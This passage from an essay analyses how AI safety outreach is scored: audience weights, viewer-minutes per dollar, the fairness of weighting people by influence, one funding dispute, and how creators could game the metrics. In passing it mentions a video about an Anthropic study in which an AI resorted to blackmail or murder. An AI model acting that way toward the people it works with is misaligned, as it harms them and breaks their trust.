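The comparison might have looked quite different if it had included Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Chen wanted to include it because of its powerful listeners. Abramovitch agreed that the audience was very valuable, citing billionaires and talented students. He left the podcast out because he thought very few of its episodes counted as AI safety, and because nobody in his informal survey had named Patel as an AI safety YouTuber.

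The survey answers are a poor reason to give the podcast a low score, because they show how people classify Patel, which has little to do with what his listeners might do after an episode about AI risk. The small number of relevant episodes is a better reason, but a commenter pointed out that the weights could already account for that.

Suppose 5% of the podcast's minutes are about AI safety and the rest have no value for this purpose. If the audience weight is 100 and fidelity is 0.5, the average minute gets a combined weight of 2.5, slightly more than Cognitive Revolution's 2.4. If the audience weight is 20, it gets 0.5. The share and the weights are invented. Leaving the podcast out effectively scores it zero, which is hard to defend when plausible guesses about its value range from mediocre to excellent.

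Including Patel's podcast wouldn't settle whether to fund it, because the podcast has solid revenue of its own and a donation might not produce any more episodes. A funder could learn more by estimating the cost of getting one more good AI safety guest onto the show and counting only the minutes of that episode.

### Video hours and website hours

Comparing video with other media adds much more uncertainty than comparing one channel with another. 80,000 Hours calculated that each hour people spent watching *AI 2027* cost it $0.11. It estimates that a video hour is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of a website hour, so the equivalent of one website hour costs between $0.33 and $33. For *MechaHitler*, which cost $0.39 per hour, the range is $1.17 to $117.

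According to its own review, 80,000 Hours spent $10.38 million in 2024 and generated 578,733 hours of engagement, at an average cost of about $18 per hour (80,000 Hours, 2025). *AI 2027* is more cost-effective than this average if an hour of video is worth more than about 1/160 of an average hour of engagement. Most of the range from 1/3 to 1/300 is above that threshold, on either a linear or a logarithmic scale.

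But the $18 also covers career advice, a job board and lists of candidates for employers, which mainly lead to new jobs rather than hours of reading. Marketing cost about $3 million in 2024, and without it the figure would be under $13. People spent about 65% of the hours on the podcast and only 27% on the website. The $18 is also an average over a whole organisation, while $0.11 is the cost of its most successful video.

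A fair comparison would need the cost of producing one more hour of website reading, but 80,000 Hours' review doesn't break down spending that way, so the $18 is only a rough check on whether the video was a sensible use of money. It seems to have been, unless a video hour is worth close to 1/300 of a website hour.

### The break-even weight

When an audience weight is this uncertain, an evaluator can work backwards and ask what it would have to be for the decision to change. The break-even weight is the audience weight at which two pieces of outreach come out equally cost-effective. If the messages are equally good, it is:

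Break-even weight = weight of the other audience × the other outreach's minutes per dollar ÷ this outreach's minutes per dollar

For example, Cognitive Revolution has an audience weight of 6 and produces 240 viewer-minutes per dollar, while Rational Animations produces 30. Rational Animations would need a weight of 48 (6 × 240 ÷ 30) to match it. Abramovitch gave it a 4, and raising that to 8 would not change the order. By contrast, AI in Context and AI Species produce almost the same number of minutes per dollar, so even a small difference between their audience weights would decide which ranks first.

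The same method works for comparing a video with a private briefing. The video *AI 2027* cost about $160,000 and had 8.9 million views, or 1.8 cents per view. If briefing one lawmaker costs $5,000 (an invented figure), the same amount would buy about 278,000 views at that rate. The briefing is the better use of money only if it is worth more than that many views.

Whether a briefing is worth the break-even number of views depends on what the views lead to. One briefing wins as many signatures as roughly 500 to 1,000 emails, based on British figures for ControlAI's briefings and emails from the public. The Siliconversations video led to one email for every 40 views. At that rate, a briefing is worth only about 19,000 to 39,000 views, far below break-even. The Rational Animations collaboration led to less than one email per 700 views, which makes a briefing worth at least 340,000 views, above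 break-even.

This calculation counts only signatures, so it leaves out viewers who later donate or change careers, and anything else a briefed lawmaker does. It also assumes that the viewers could write to the politicians concerned, which most viewers of an international channel can't.

The price of a view is just as uncertain. *MechaHitler* cost about 6.4 cents per view, and at that price $5,000 buys only 78,000 views. A funder who believed 80,000 Hours' original forecast of 15,000 to 50,000 views for *AI 2027* would have expected to pay $3.20 to $10.70 per view. At those prices, a briefing would have broken even if it was worth only about 470 to 1,560 views. The funder would therefore have chosen the briefing under almost any assumptions about emails, whereas the choice has depended on those assumptions since the video succeeded.

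## Fairness, legitimacy and manipulation of the weights

Suppose a funder correctly estimated that briefing one minister would do more good than a video with 300,000 viewers. Some people would still think it wrong to choose the briefing, because of what the choice implies about the viewers or about who gets to shape policy. Others would ask who set the numbers behind the estimate and what that person stood to gain.

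### Do the weights rank people?

An evaluator who gives a senator a weight of 1,000 and a cleaner a weight of 1 seems to say that the senator matters more. Abramovitch and Chen's term "quality of audience" reinforces this impression, as does their example of a dying viewer with a weight of 0, which gives no value to the viewer's own interest in hearing the message.

The usual reply is that a weight measures consequences. Will Crouch made this argument about medicine in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Giving priority to good people* (2012). He imagined a rescuer who can save only one of two drowning strangers with the same age and life expectancy. One is a medical researcher about to make a breakthrough that will save tens of thousands of lives, and the other works on a factory line. Crouch held that the two lives have equal value in themselves, but that saving the researcher also saves her future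 patients, so the rescuer is comparing one life with thousands. He wanted health services to take this into account, and thought that schools should, other things being equal, spend more on talented children.

Many readers disliked the argument. One suggested, sarcastically, that hospitals keep beds free for "high-impact philosophers". Another pointed out that people mostly don't choose their talents, so Crouch's policy would favour those who are already privileged. Crouch answered that the aim isn't to reward the researcher, and that the people the researcher saves will include the very poor. Readers also thought it unfair to deny someone treatment because people in his occupation do less good on average. Crouch replied that probabilities are enough to act on. They are enough to predict effects, but these readers were asking what a hospital owes each patient, which better predictions don't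 settle.

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, had already defended a much narrower version. They assessed eight principles for allocating resources such as organs and vaccines, including priority for people who can help others, such as workers who make flu vaccine. They wrote that this priority doesn't treat such workers as "counting for more in themselves", which is essentially Crouch's reply. But they would use it only in some public health emergencies, and they stressed that the person should be indispensable. They warned that such systems encourage abuse, as draft deferments for students did, and that deciding who is useful can require demeaning inquiries. In the 1960s, Seattle's policy for allocating scarce dialysis machines favoured parents and churchgoers, and one critic objected that a nonconformist like Henry David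 Thoreau would have fared badly under it.

Weights are easier to defend in outreach than in medicine, because much less is at stake for the person who misses out. A patient who doesn't get dialysis dies, while someone who doesn't see a video about AI can usually find it later for free. Outreach also mostly asks people to do something for others, such as writing a letter or giving money. Giving more weight to people who can help more doesn't insult everyone else, just as a flight attendant who asks for a doctor isn't insulting the other passengers.

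This defence is weaker when outreach benefits the people it reaches. A video about AI and work might help a viewer prepare for losing her job, and a course might help a student start a career. If the course rejects a student because few people from his university become researchers, he has much the same complaint as the factory worker.

The medical cases also suggest which weights are acceptable. A high weight for the minister responsible for AI resembles priority for vaccine workers, because it depends on what her job allows her to do. But Abramovitch also lists being "extremely intelligent" as something that makes a viewer valuable, which is closer to the Seattle policy because it rates the person without naming anything the viewer might do. An evaluator can avoid this by giving weight only to specific actions, such as research or voting on a bill.

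### Power and the claim to be informed

Political equality is the idea that people should have roughly the same say in how they are governed. An evaluator who weights by influence steers information toward people who already have more say, which could widen the gap. If ministers and donors hear the arguments years before everyone else, they may have settled the main options by the time the public joins in.

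People may also have a claim to be informed regardless of their influence, just as a doctor would tell a patient about a fatal illness even if no treatment existed. If AI could kill everyone, a farmer in Kenya has as much at stake as a senator, but the farmer's audience weight is close to zero because she can do so little about it.

Advocates can reply that informing officials is ordinary politics. Unions, churches and patients' groups all brief lawmakers, starting with the ones who can help. The officials are free to disagree, and voters can remove them. Staying away wouldn't make access more equal either. British ministers already meet the AI industry far more often than they meet ControlAI, so advocates who refused to meet them would leave them with an even more one-sided view.

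This is a good defence of most briefings, but it doesn't cover outreach to billionaires or company founders, whom voters can't remove. Outreach that steers a billionaire's money into politics adds to influence that nobody voted for. Ordinary advocacy also involves many groups with different funders, but most AI safety money comes from Coefficient Giving, so its audience weights could largely determine who hears about AI risk from advocates.

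The funders also have interests at stake. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn invested early in Anthropic, and industry-backed political committees accuse the movement of promoting regulation that would favour the company. Anthropic says that all AI companies, including itself, need more scrutiny. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, sees a risk that many people in AI safety are "too cozy with AI companies" and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt those companies much. Giving company leaders high weights could make this worse, because advocates who need access to them have a reason to soften their message.

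Another problem is that the evaluator decides what counts as a good outcome, and therefore whose actions count as valuable. One of Crouch's critics objected that people disagree about what is good. Crouch answered that any plausible moral view favours making people better off. Nearly everyone would likewise prefer to survive, but people disagree about whether to ban superintelligence and how much attention extinction deserves compared with other problems. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans working on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on relationships. Merve Hickok, head of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money flowing into opposing camps has polarised the field at a time when civil rights need more attention.

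A funder can reasonably think that the public has its priorities wrong, but she should make sure that officials know whose priorities they are hearing. At each briefing, her advocates could say who is paying for it, that many experts disagree, and what voters worry about more. Doing so might win them fewer signatures, but it would remove much of the unfairness.

### Who is "not in the room"

Evaluators may also overrate people who resemble them. They know which of their colleagues changed careers after watching a video and can easily imagine a programmer joining the field, but they are less likely to know what a union official in Nairobi could do for AI safety.

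In the comments on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Trazzi said Abramovitch's scores would make sense to him if they were meant to show how to reach "the kind of people who walk in at Taco Tuesday", one of the San Francisco gatherings where Abramovitch did his informal survey. He conceded that some of those people could become good safety researchers. But a funder shouldn't use a ranking made for that purpose to decide how to reach voters or nurses.

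Janet Oganah, the TikTok creator from the Frame Fellowship, was born in Kenya and has spent most of her adult life in London. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer, "Being in San Francisco makes you realize who is not in the room." She thinks many people are starting to feel the effects of AI "in a completely different way". If she is right, evaluators in San Francisco could misjudge both which messages would move those people and how much those people could do.

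Such a bias can sustain itself. Suppose, for illustration, that two equally talented groups watch different channels, and 90% of the field's current staff come from the first group. An evaluator asks staff what they watched and funds channels in proportion to their answers, so 90% of the money goes to the first group's channels. If each dollar recruits the same number of people from either group, 90% of new staff will also come from the first group, and the next survey will have the same result. The evaluator sees nothing wrong because the channels she funds do produce recruits.

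Some people in the field recognise the problem. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* argues for a programme to train content creators, on the grounds that the field has long struggled to extend its reach and trust "beyond the AI safety and EA [effective altruism] bubble". But training new creators won't help much if funders then score their audiences by the number of AI researchers in them.

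### The dispute between Trazzi and Abramovitch

Even an evaluator who knows an audience well can favour one project over another, because the formula multiplies three subjective weights and small biases compound. Setting each weight 30% too low cuts the final score by about two-thirds (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34), though no single weight looks unreasonable.

Trazzi had some reason to worry about this. Before the ranking came out, he posted a proposal on Manifund, *Grow an AI safety TikTok channel to reach tens of millions of people*, asking for $40,000 to post AI safety clips for 20 weeks. Abramovitch, who recommends grants on the platform, questioned whether posting one to three clips a day was full-time work. He said paying $100,000 a year for it showed that spending in effective altruism had "gotten a bit out of control", and that students or people in poorer countries could achieve 4 to 5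 times as much for the money. He also said he would be doing a project on impact per dollar. Trazzi replied that he spent five or six hours a day searching podcasts for clips and another two or three editing and uploading them. Drew Spartz, whose own channel later ranked near the top, defended him and called the work highly skilled.

Abramovitch then gave Trazzi's two channels the lowest combined weights that Trazzi reported, 0.2 for The Inside View on YouTube and 0.1 for the TikTok clips. Trazzi pointed out that one of The Inside View's most popular videos was an interview with Robert Miles, whose own channel got a weight 60 times as high. The podcast Cognitive Revolution, whose weight was 12 times as high, had also reposted one of his interviews. Another commenter agreed that 0.2 was inconsistent with the other channels' weights, but thought 0.1 might be fair for TikTok.

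They also disagreed about the process. Trazzi said he had warned that the draft missed important data and offered to help, but that Abramovitch refused to delay publication. Abramovitch said he had asked Trazzi for viewer-minutes but received only view counts. Trazzi answered that the request came on the planned day of publication, when he was away from his computer, and that TikTok doesn't provide total viewer-minutes. Chen said that he and Abramovitch had very little time for the project and preferred to publish early and correct mistakes in public.

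Abramovitch denied adjusting the weights to make Trazzi look worse. He said he and Chen had planned the project before Trazzi asked for money, and he linked to his earlier criticisms so readers could judge for themselves. He apologised for singling Trazzi out over a complaint he had about many projects. He also noted that creators in general wanted him to use methods that would improve their numbers.

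Trazzi's alternative weights favour his own channel, The Inside View. He raised its weight from 0.2 to 2.7, which would lift the channel from 12 QAVM per dollar to about 160. He gave it the maximum score for alignment because he naturally posts what he believes. Alignment in the formula means agreement with the evaluator's own values, so any sincere creator who rates her own channel will score well on it. But he gave his TikTok clips only 0.75 for alignment, and he publicly halved their fidelity score after criticism.

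None of this shows that Abramovitch acted in bad faith, since someone who honestly thought reposted clips were poor value would likely have given the same low scores. But he had said publicly that the project fell below his standard for funding before he helped set three subjective numbers that determined its score. Chen had the opposite conflict, because he had given Trazzi a small amount for the clips and helped fund his earlier documentary. In his introduction to Abramovitch's ranking, Chen also disclosed that videos were among Manifund's most popular projects and that it might run a fellowship for creators. It would have been better if people with no stake in these channels had set the weights.

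### How creators could chase the score

Creators can also manipulate a score once money depends on it. Abramovitch wrote that he was "slightly worried about goodharting", where people aim for a high score until the score no longer reflects what it was meant to measure.

Paid advertising offers one way to cheat. Trazzi showed that if a channel buys nearly all its views and the evaluator assumes that people watch 33% of each video, the number of views cancels out. The score then depends only on the video's length and the price of a view:

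Viewer-minutes per dollar = 0.33 × video length ÷ price per view

If a creator promotes a two-hour podcast at $0.03 per view and people leave after 15 seconds, the formula gives her about 1,300 viewer-minutes per dollar, when the true figure is about 8. Trazzi suspected that some podcasts had mostly paid views, and suggested checking their likes. A video with 50 likes from 20,000 views has a like rate of 0.25%, which he said is 20 to 40 times too low for a video people found on their own. Counting the advertising as a cost, as Abramovitch does, fixes this only if the minutes come from actual watch data.

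Audience weights can be manipulated in similar ways. If an evaluator gives extra weight to channels with famous subscribers, a creator can ask a few well-known acquaintances to subscribe.

One commenter proposed measuring quality by shares, likes and comments instead of subjective weights. That would leave the evaluator less room for favouritism but make it easier for creators to cheat by buying likes or provoking comments. It would also favour alarming titles. Spartz's change from "blackmail" to "murder" drew on a detail in Anthropic's paper, but a less careful creator could get the same clicks by making something up. A subjective fidelity weight at least lets an evaluator mark such a video down.

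### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weighted and unweighted results together | Hidden judgements | Readers can pick the result they like |
| Ranges instead of single weights | False precision | Many projects become impossible to rank |
| Caps on weights | A few powerful viewers dominating the result | Undervalues briefings of lawmakers |
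| Weights fixed in advance by several raters | Favouritism | Time, and raters may share the same biases |
| Separate rankings by aim | Mixing incompatible goals | Doesn't show how to divide money between aims |
| Minimum share for broad outreach | The claim to be informed, and narrowness | Some effectiveness, if the weights are right |

Publishing both sets of results takes little effort, and Abramovitch did it. He also invited readers to copy his spreadsheet and enter their own weights. Chen added the combined weight for each channel late in the process. Abramovitch had been reluctant to include it because he thought it might lead to arguments. It did, but it also made it easier for Trazzi to spot the 60-fold gap with Miles.

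Ranges would have shown the uncertainty in the ranking but made it less useful. If each of the three weights could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, a score of 100 could be anything from 12.5 to 800. Persad and colleagues favour some use of lotteries in medicine because lotteries are hard to corrupt and stop small differences between similar candidates from deciding the outcome. A funder could likewise draw lots between projects whose ranges mostly overlap.

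A cap on audience weights works for comparing YouTube channels, where Abramovitch already doubts weights above 100, but it would be a mistake for comparing videos with briefings. If a 30-minute briefing for one lawmaker costs $5,000 (invented figures), a cap of 100 limits it to 0.6 weighted minutes per dollar. Almost any video would beat that, so the evaluator would reject the briefing without considering what the lawmaker could do.

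The best protection against favouritism is to have several people set the weights before anyone calculates the results. They could work from descriptions of the audiences with the channels' names removed, and anyone who had funded or publicly criticised a project could sit out. Taking the median would limit the damage one biased rater could do. If five raters give 2, 3, 4, 5 and 100, the average is 22.8 and the median is 4. But the rater who said 100 may know that a minister watches the show, so the raters should share their reasons before settling on a number. Some raters should come from outside the field and outside San Francisco, or the median will just reflect what people in the field and the city already think.

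Separate rankings for recruitment, policy and awareness would keep the weights chosen for one aim from affecting the rankings for another. Persad and colleagues make a similar point about funeral directors, who might deserve priority in a flu pandemic but not in a shortage of intensive-care beds. In the discussion of Trazzi's grant on Manifund, Chen argued that people in effective altruism too often look for one right answer about cost-effectiveness. Separate rankings would leave more room for disagreement, though a funder would still have to decide how much to spend on each aim.

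All these remedies make the score a better or more honest estimate of effects. Only a minimum share for broad outreach addresses the claim that people should hear about a danger to their lives whether or not they can do anything about it. To use invented numbers, suppose a funder has $1,000,000, and her best option produces 200 weighted minutes per dollar while broad outreach produces 50. Spending 20% on broad outreach reduces the total by 15%, from 200 million weighted minutes to 170 million. She may recover some of that loss by learning how unfamiliar audiences respond, which would improve her weights.

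She would need to define "broad" carefully. If it just means many views, the cheapest way to meet the minimum is to buy more views from people who already watch science videos. Counting people new to the message, in places and occupations that the rest of her spending doesn't reach, would be harder to fake and closer to the purpose.
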